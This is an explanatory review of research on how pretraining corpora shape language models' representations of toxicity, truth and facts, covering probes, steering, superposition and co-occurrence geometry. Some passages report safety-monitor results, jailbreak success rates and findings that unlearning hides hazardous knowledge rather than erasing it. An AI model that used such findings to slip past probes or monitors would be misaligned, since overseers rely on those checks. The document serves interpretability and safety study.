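# How pretraining data shapes language models' internal representations of safety-relevant concepts

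## What a representation is, and how training data could change it

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Some patterns in these numbers correlate with properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true, a remark is hostile, or a request would help someone do harm. Researchers call the pattern that corresponds to a concept the model's *representation* of it. The representations of truth, toxicity, harm and the model's own identity matter for safety because developers would like to read them to check the model or edit them to change its output. Most attempts to shape these representations come after the model has learned from the trillions of words in its pretraining corpus. A smaller line of research investigates whether removing,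 adding, rewriting, labelling or reordering text in that corpus changes the representations, and whether these early changes last longer than changes made later.

### Prediction, layers and the stages of training

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the *residual stream*. A typical layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of thousands of units called *neurons*. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

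Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. This objective does not refer to toxicity or truth. If a model forms a representation of toxicity, it is probably because hostile text continues differently from polite text, so separating the two improves the predictions for both. The corpus should therefore affect which representations form, since training is unlikely to produce one for a distinction that seldom helps prediction. Only experiments can show how large this effect is and which concepts it applies to.

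*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training and uses a very large body of text. *Midtraining*, the last part of base-model training, uses a smaller and better selected mixture. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Two post-training methods come up repeatedly in safety research: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses with the better one labelled. Users of a finished model may train it further on their own data. When that data is harmless, such as mathematics, researchers call this *benign fine-tuning* and use it to test whether safety behaviour survives.

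### Directions, probes and steering

Most work on representations assumes that a concept corresponds roughly to a *direction*, a vector in activation space along which the concept varies. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support for the hypothesis as overwhelming, but notes that the hypothesis does not imply that every concept has a clean direction of its own.

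A toy case with invented numbers shows how researchers find and use a direction. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and four sentences produce these:

| Sentence | Class | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot. | hostile | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| People like you disgust me. | hostile | (3, 6) | 6.6 |
| The train leaves at nine. | harmless | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| She watered the plants. | harmless | (0, 2) | 1.6 |

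The hostile pair averages (4, 5) and the harmless pair (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8). A sentence's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The point halfway between the two means scores 3.9, and a simple rule is to call anything above that hostile. A new sentence, "Nobody wants you here", has activation (2, 5) and scores 1.2 + 4.0 = 5.2, so it is classified as hostile.

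This rule is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. Real probes work in hundreds or thousands of dimensions and often use a fitted classifier instead of the difference of means. Researchers judge probes by their accuracy on examples not used to train them.

*Steering* uses the same vector to change activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. With α = −2, the new sentence's activation moves from (2, 5) to (0.8, 3.4), and its score drops to 3.2, below the cut-off. The later layers then compute from the altered activation.

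The toy data has a flaw. Both hostile sentences contain "you" and neither harmless one does, so the direction may track second-person address as much as hostility, and the new sentence also contains "you". *Signatures of Steerability* raises the same worry about real contrastive data, where other factors that occur together with the concept can contaminate the direction.

### More concepts than dimensions

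*Superposition* is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the activations carry. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens.

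*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. When features overlap, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is present. This interference stays small as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Even a single dimension can hold two sparse features, one as positive values and the other as negative, because they are rarely present together. A decoder that discards negative values can then recover the first feature almost perfectly, and one that discards positive values can do the same for the second, but a purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Linear probes are therefore rather weak at reading activations that hold more features than dimensions, and a poor score can mean that the concept is present in a form the probe cannot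 read.

Overlap also means that steering one concept can unintentionally change others. Suppose slang has the direction (0, 1) in the toy model. Its cosine with the hostility direction is 0.8, so subtracting two units of hostility also lowers the slang score by 1.6. The score for a concept with direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to hostility, would not change. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this overlap *entanglement*, measures it by the absolute cosine between directions, and suggests that a concept with little training data ends up more entangled. If so, the choice of training data could affect how much later steering of one concept changes others.

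*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related in the data. Toxicity and anger, for example, probably should overlap somewhat, and a data intervention that reduced their cosine similarity to zero might have damaged both representations.

Cosine similarity also does not predict the side effects of steering very well. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about fifty behaviours each, such as concision or disclosure of uncertainty, and had a separate model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Even the best of several measures of similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. This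 is partly because cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot capture side effects that depend on which of two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, while steering towards disclosure reduced thoroughness. An experiment that finds lower entanglement after a change of corpus therefore still has to steer the model and measure the side effects to show that they have decreased.

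### Are single neurons cleaner than researchers assumed?

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) judged individual neurons to be a poor unit of analysis because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

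In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reopened the question in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata blames the jumble in that vision model on architectural problems and weak tools. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations count separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related ones. He presents this as a working hypothesis and grants that the figure depends on what counts as one thing. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a related model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

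*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

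*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity result with a similar test on 23 open models, using the same 2.9% allowance. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

Superposition would remain even if each neuron had one clear meaning. If 286,000 neurons each write one vector into a residual stream a few thousand numbers wide, those vectors must overlap. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can look polysemantic even when the underlying directions are all at right angles, because those directions do not line up with the neurons. The 2026 findings weaken the older argument for superposition, which relied on polysemantic neurons, and they make the neuron a second unit in which to look for changes.

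### Five ways to alter a corpus, and four things that might change

Deliberate changes to a training corpus, or *data interventions*, come in five kinds:

- Filtering removes documents or tokens, for instance every page that a toxicity classifier flags.
- Upsampling raises the share of one kind of text, by repeating it or by adding more of it.
- Rewriting replaces a passage with a new version, such as an abusive post recast as a discussion of abuse.
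- Annotation keeps the original text and inserts labels or comments, such as a tag that marks a harmful document.
- Reordering keeps the same text and changes its place in the training sequence.

All of these methods change more than the target concept. Filtering shrinks the corpus and removes whatever else the deleted pages contained, while upsampling reduces the share of all other text. A model trained on the altered corpus may differ from its control model in any of four ways, and each needs its own test.

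| What might change | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Whether the concept can be decoded | Accuracy of a probe on held-out text |
| How entangled it is | Absolute cosine with other concepts' directions |
| Whether the model uses it | Remove or steer the direction and measure the output |
| What behaviour it is tied to | Observe whether the output imitates, discusses or refuses, and trace that to the representation |

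The fourth can vary while the other three stay fixed. For example, two models might represent hostility equally well and rely on that representation equally heavily, but one might use it to reply with hostility and the other to decline.

A high probe score shows that information can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. These tasks assign random labels to words and measure how well a probe still scores. A probe that passes this check may still be reading information that plays no part in the output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to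 close nested brackets in the right order. The depth of nesting was readable from the residual stream, yet deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. However, further tests suggested that the deleted directions do help to compute that link, so it would be too strong to call them unused.

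The gap between decoding and causal influence also appears in a larger model and for a safety-relevant concept. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many rarely active features. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own True/False answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Earlier work had already shown that this probe's direction affects answers, so the result does not make the probe useless, but it shows that much of the information a good probe picks up can have little effect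 on the model's answers. The size of the gap also varies by model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models did fairly well on both decoding and causal influence, whereas Qwen3 14B often showed decent decoding with little causal influence.

A low probe score doesn't prove that a concept is absent either. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer although a linear probe could barely recover the count from them. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a six-level scale and put a successful probe near the bottom. The upper levels require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour.

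Behaviour on its own is an equally poor guide to representation. In the toy model, suppose that a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the hostility score passes 3.9. If that threshold is raised to 6.3, the model will answer "You are an idiot" as if it were harmless, though no activation in the table has changed. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models after "unlearning", training meant to erase hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A benchmark that scored only the models' answers would have counted the hidden knowledge as removed. Similarly, if a model produces fewer toxic sentences after a change of corpus, its representation of toxicity may have changed, or only its tendency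 to act on that representation.

### How useful activation methods are in safety so far

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its results informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch misuse. Existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs shifted from short to long. Better designs helped, but broad reliability also required varied training data. Pairing probes with a language model prompted as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the money.

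*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared activation methods with ordinary safeguards on equal terms. The best text-reading monitor detected harmful responses slightly better than the best probe (0.996 against 0.982, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). But probes that reuse activations the model has already computed need far less extra computation. The text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much as one of the probes.

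Steering reduced harmful compliance less than DPO did. On a role-play attack called AIM, the three untreated models complied with 41% of harmful requests on average. This *attack success rate* fell to 3% with DPO and to 31% with the strongest of three steering methods, while the two simpler methods barely changed it. After benign fine-tuning on general instruction data, the DPO models' rate rose to 44%. That was still better than the untreated models' 74% after the same fine-tuning, but most of the protection was lost even though no one was trying to remove it. Such losses are a practical reason to test whether safety built in during pretraining lasts longer. Guan and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. They passed the responses of one fine-tuned DPO model through a larger model, used a probe on the larger model's activations to flag responses, and replaced the flagged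 ones with refusals. The average success rate over two attacks fell from 50% to 4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

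## How often words appear together, and the geometry that results

*Co-occurrence* is how often two words or statements appear in the same stretch of text. It is the easiest property of a corpus to compare with a model's representations, because counting it requires only access to the corpus and no judgement about meaning. One line of work measures how often two names must appear together in the training data before a model handles the fact linking them in a simple, linear way. Another uses a table of co-occurrences to derive the shape that a group of words will form in activation space. The two lead to rather different expectations about what removing text from the corpus would do.

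### Facts as linear maps

A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). By the middle layers, the activation at the last token of the subject's name already contains much of the model's information about him. The later layers then extract the instrument rather than, say, the birthplace. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that, for many relations, applying one matrix and one offset to the subject's activation gives nearly the same result as all the later layers together.

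This approximation is a *linear relational embedding* (LRE). Let s be the subject's activation at a middle layer and o the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next token. The real route from s to o is a long nonlinear computation. To approximate it, researchers take eight example subjects, compute for each how o responds to small changes in s (the Jacobian), and average the results into a matrix W. They average the remaining offsets into a vector b. The approximation is

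o ≈ βWs + b

where β is a scaling factor, usually above 1, because the averaged matrix tends to understate how strongly o responds. The same W and b have to work for every musician.

Two scores measure how well LREs do. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same next token. *Causality* is the share of edits, calculated by using the formula in reverse, that make the intended answer the model's top prediction. For example, to change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, researchers subtract Davis's o from that of a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and multiply the difference by an approximate inverse of W. They add the result to Davis's activation s and let the later layers run. If the LRE is a good description, the model's top prediction should now be "guitar". Because causality tests steering, a high score is evidence that the model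 uses the information as well as containing it.

Hernandez and colleagues tested LREs for 47 relations in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. For others, such as the link from a company to its chief executive, the LRE often failed even on examples that the model answered correctly.

### Counting pairs in OLMo's training batches

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation of this difference in the training data. They used OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints, so they could reconstruct the training batches and count what a model had been trained on by any given step. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 subjects and objects, and counted a co-occurrence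 whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. They then fitted LREs for 24 factual relations at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They did not have the training batches for GPT-J, so they counted pairs within whole documents of its corpus instead.

Causality scores correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects co-occurred (r = 0.82) than with subject counts alone (0.66) or object counts alone (0.59), so co-occurrence seems to matter more than the frequency of either one. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The threshold was highest for the smallest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

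These thresholds held at every stage of training. Relations that had passed the threshold by the 41-billion-token checkpoint already had good LREs at that point. This partly addresses the concern that counts and linearity are correlated only because both rise during training.

A model can also know a fact without representing it linearly. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. Each star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. In this study, frequency is therefore more informative about how a model represents a fact than about whether it knows the fact.

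The thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they do not show that a particular fact becomes linear at its thousandth mention. More importantly, the study is correlational, and Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions because pretraining comparison models on data with altered counts would cost too much. Common relations may also differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Countries and capitals, for example, probably appear in more varied text than obscure stars do. For eight commonsense relations, such as a fruit and the colour of its skin, the correlation was only 0.42. This may be partly a problem of counting, since a passage can explain what a historian does without containing the phrase "researching history".

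*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, after fitting LREs for 28 relations. Co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, less than the frequency of the object alone (0.57), while subject frequency had no significant correlation (0.14). The two studies are not directly comparable, since the later one used rank correlations and measured faithfulness rather than causality. Faithfulness can also be high just because many answers start with the same word. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a formula that always returns "University" would score well on those.

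Rohweder and colleagues got a better prediction from the subject's activation. They placed each subject's name in the neutral prompt "is known for" and estimated which tokens its activation made the model likely to produce. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the answer the model gave, right or wrong, when prompted with the relation. This score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across relations, although the estimate used no information about the relation. They interpret this to mean that a relation is linear when its answers are already prominent among the tokens that the subjects' names make likely. Frequent co-occurrence is one plausible way for an answer to become prominent, but the study does not test this.

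Controlled changes in frequency affect a model's output. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) invented 100 people in 50 pairs and gave existing models further training in which some names appeared with certain keywords more often than others. Each run started from the same checkpoint and varied only the schedule of exposure. In the test, the model had to choose between two people whose biographies both contained the keyword, so the keyword could not identify the right one. The earlier frequencies still changed which person the model preferred. This is causal evidence about output preferences, but the experiment did not measure whether the activations had become more linear, and it used continued training rather than pretraining from scratch.

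How linearly a model represents knowledge may affect what it learns later. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers of known relations with arbitrary labels. For example, Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra", so the correct label for Paris would be "crab". They fine-tuned models on some of the places without revealing the rule, then tested whether the models also labelled Munich "crab". Across 70 relations in eleven models, the models generalised better on relations whose original answers a linear probe could read more easily before fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. The correlations remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after the analysis controlled for the model's accuracy on the original relation, how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects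 and answers. A change of corpus that made some knowledge more linear might therefore also change how well a model generalises from fine-tuning that relies on that knowledge, but none of these studies tested that whole chain.

### Estimating the corpus from the model

Merullo and colleagues also worked in reverse, using a model's representations to estimate how often terms appeared in its corpus. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on LRE faithfulness and causality measurements plus the model's accuracy and confidence. For relations the forest wasn't trained on, its estimate of how often an object appeared was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Without the LRE measurements, that share was roughly 30 percentage points lower.

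The method partly transfers between models. A regression fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J predicted 65% of object counts to within a factor of ten, compared with 42% using accuracy and confidence alone and 31% for always guessing the average. From GPT-J to OLMo, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. Estimates of co-occurrence were less useful. On OLMo, 68% were within a factor of ten, compared with 67% for guessing the average.

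Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the regression estimated 5,826 appearances with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry. The method might help show what broad kinds of text an open model was trained on when its developer keeps the corpus secret, but it could not confirm that a filter had removed a particular fact.

### From a table of counts to a circle

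Some concepts involve a whole group of words rather than a pair. Language models arrange the twelve months in a circle, in calendar order, and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these shapes from how often words appear together. The proofs concern word embeddings like those produced by word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, learned only from which words appear near which others.

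The starting point is a table with a row and a column for every word. Its entry for words i and j is

M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if they appeared together only by chance. An entry of 0 means the words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. If they appear together twice as often as that, the entry is (2 − 1)/1.5, or about 0.67. Entries are always between −2 and 2.

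Training gives each word a vector, and the dot products between these vectors approximate the entries in this table. The best approximation comes from the table's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word, and multiplying it by the table only scales it by a factor called its *eigenvalue*. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's number in the list times the square root of the eigenvalue's size. An embedding with 100 dimensions keeps the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

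Four seasons are enough to show how a circle appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Resulting coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
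| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, which makes the matrix *circulant*. Its eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the list (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives every season the same value. The repeated eigenvalue 1 belongs to (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, and to (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn. The last list, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0 and contributes nothing.

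The coordinates in the table come from scaling each list to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Their dot products reproduce the original entries. For winter and spring, the dot product is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5, and for winter and summer it is 0.5 − 0.5, or 0. The first coordinate is the same for every season, so it only moves the group as a whole. The other two place the seasons at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.71, rather than an ellipse, because the two contrasts have equal eigenvalues and therefore the same scale.

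Karkada and colleagues found that, in English Wikipedia, the table entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The months' part of the table is therefore close to circulant, and the same mathematics applies with twelve points. The largest repeated pair of eigenvalues gives a circle, and smaller pairs add waves that repeat two or more times a year. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can recover a year from the waves along that curve, even though no single coordinate is the date.

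The predicted shapes also appear in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a full language model, where the months form a circle. "May" sits out of place when the prompt is just the word, because it is also a verb, but the distortion fades over the layers when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. The years in the Wikipedia embeddings have small kinks around the two world wars, which have an unusually large number of Wikipedia articles. A surplus of text on one subject can thus distort part of a representation without changing its overall shape.

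### What happens if the months never meet?

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that name two months. They replaced every month-to-month entry in the table of co-occurrence statistics with 0, the value for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts, and recomputed the embeddings. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the original entries. The paper describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed only the statistics used to compute word embeddings and did not retrain a language model on a corpus without those sentences.

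The circle remains because many other words are associated with particular seasons. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". These words still connect the months to one another after the direct connections between months are removed.

Suppose each season in the four-season example has one companion word, such as "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", and the companions relate to the seasons and to one another just as the seasons originally related to one another. All sixteen season-to-season entries are then set to 0. An approximation that used every eigenvector of the new eight-word table would reproduce those zeros exactly. But the three largest eigenvalues belong to patterns that seasons and companions share. An embedding that keeps only those three restores each deleted entry to 45% of its old value,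 so winter and spring have a dot product of 0.22 instead of 0, and the seasons again form a circle, though a smaller one. With ten companions per season, the deleted entries return to 85% of their old values.

This also explains the condition about dimensions. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry in the table can also reproduce the deletion, but one with fewer dimensions can reproduce only the strongest shared patterns, and deleting 144 entries among hundreds of millions hardly changes those. Karkada and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified vocabulary in which every word has a season, where the effect of deleting any fixed number of entries on the leading eigenvectors disappears as the number of words grows.

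They also tested whether the months' circular order comes from how often months appear with other words. The months kept that order in a table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still with no data on how often months appear with each other. When number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the order was lost. Adding more seasonal words reduced the error further.

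### Hierarchies from the same table

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the argument to categories within categories. It takes its hierarchy from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. On average, the rate at which two words co-occur falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in this hierarchy.

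Suppose that "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each have a co-occurrence score of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their branch and 0.1 with words in the other branch. The largest eigenvalue of this table of scores, 1.7, belongs to a pattern that treats all four words alike. The next, 1.3, belongs to the contrast between plants and animals. The contrasts within each branch, flower against tree and bird against fish, have eigenvalues of 0.5. Broad distinctions therefore appear in earlier coordinates than finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove this ordering for regular trees in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

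The prediction held for word2vec embeddings across many small trees sampled from WordNet, which matched the theory much better than trees with shuffled words. It also held for the *unembedding* vectors of Gemma 2B, the fixed vectors the model uses to score each token as a possible next token. But these vectors are weights, not activations produced while the model reads text. The study also excluded words with several meanings within the sampled vocabulary, so it does not show how a model places an ambiguous word in the hierarchy.

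Earlier work had found that the step from a general concept to a narrower one, such as from animal to bird, is nearly at right angles to the direction of the general concept. One explanation was that this arrangement is useful because it would let a model change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart reproduced the near-right angles from their co-occurrence model alone, so an orderly arrangement of directions is not enough to show that a model has developed a special mechanism for using it.

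### Where co-occurrence stops being enough

A word embedding has one vector per word, whereas a language model computes a new activation in every context. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how much of a token's average activation can be predicted from co-occurrence. For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they replaced the model's attention with a fixed table of how much each token attends to each other token on average, and used that table to predict the tokens' average activations layer by layer. They then repeated the prediction with a table built from co-occurrence within five words.

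In GPT-2, predictions from average attention had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 with the true averages, compared with 0.83 for predictions from co-occurrence and 0.80 for predictions that ignored all surrounding words. In Gemma 2, the figures were 0.83, 0.72 and 0.69. Co-occurrence improved on ignoring context by only between a quarter and a third as much as average attention did. This suggests that a model's average representations reflect more than pair counts, though it does not refute Karkada and colleagues, who predict the arrangement of particular groups of words.

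Such averages describe models most completely very early in training. Adler and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, and replaced the attention output for frequent tokens with an average-based prediction that ignores word order. This hardly changed the models' prediction loss through about the first hundred training steps. After roughly step 128, the gap between the loss with and without the replacement grew quickly as the models began to use context-specific information, and it kept growing until the end of training.

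Recognising safety-relevant concepts depends heavily on context. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless even though it contains a violent verb. A table of how often pairs of words appear together can represent which words usually occur near "kill", but recognising that this request is harmless depends on the rest of the sentence.

### Rare facts and widely shared structure

Frequency seems to matter a great deal for the facts in Merullo and colleagues' study, while the months still form a circle after every direct co-occurrence among them is deleted. These results are less contradictory than they look, because an LRE score measures whether one linear map works for a whole relation, whereas the deletion test measures how a group of words is arranged. The concepts also differ in how much other text reflects them. The use of thousands of words varies with the season, but few words apart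 from "trumpet" indicate that a musician plays the trumpet.

This difference suggests that deleting the few documents that state a specific fact could leave the model with little from which to reconstruct it. Filtering out the most explicit examples of a broad concept may change much less, because the remaining corpus is full of words that vary with that concept. Hostility is probably more like the seasons in this respect, and the exact steps of a dangerous procedure more like the musician's instrument, which matters for filtering hazardous subjects. Truth is harder to place because no particular vocabulary marks true statements, although they may cluster together in text.

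These are extrapolations. Merullo and colleagues tested factual and commonsense relations, and Karkada and colleagues tested time and geography. Neither study examined harm or deception, and neither pretrained a language model on a deliberately altered corpus.

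## Truth, falsehood and deception

Language models tend to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in their activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that this direction could arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false ones near other false ones. The paper calls this the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better, which lowers its prediction loss.

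If the hypothesis is right, the truth direction depends on a property of the corpus that a data intervention could change. The hypothesis does not yet cover deception, which also involves what a speaker believes and intends.

### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false mentions cluster within articles in MAVEN-Fact, a dataset that labels whether each event mentioned in an article happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions labeled certainly true or certainly false, from 2,913 articles, and 2.09% of these were certainly false. If false mentions were spread randomly across articles, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time (0.0209 squared). The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

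This is weaker evidence than it looks. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone, so a "certainly false" event is one that the text says did not happen. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time", and the event "stop" counts as certainly false even though the sentence may be true. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the articles as news, but they come from Wikipedia (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*). So the figures show that mentions of events that did not happen cluster together. Untrue claims probably cluster too, given that conspiracy websites exist, but these figures do not measure that.

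### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world to study the hypothesis in isolation. Each training example consists of four tokens for a subject, its attribute, a second subject and that subject's attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from the full list of attributes. Whether the first attribute is correct therefore predicts almost perfectly whether the second is. An example's *truth bit* records whether its attributes are correct.

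The value of the truth bit follows from a short calculation. Prediction loss in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and there are A attributes in total. If it ignores the truth bit, its best strategy is to give the memorised attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the whole list. If it uses the truth bit, it can be certain in the first case and spread everything evenly in the second. Its loss on the second attribute is then:

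| | Both attributes correct | Both attributes random |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the truth bit | −log₂ ρ | log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) |
| Uses the truth bit | 0 | log₂ A |
| Saving | −log₂ ρ | −log₂(1 − ρ) |

The table neglects the small chance that a random draw happens to be correct, which disappears as A grows. The first column applies with probability ρ and the second with probability 1 − ρ, so the average saving is

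H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This saving is the *binary entropy* of ρ. It is 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 (0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32) and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. It peaks at 1 bit when half the examples are true and falls to zero when all of them are.

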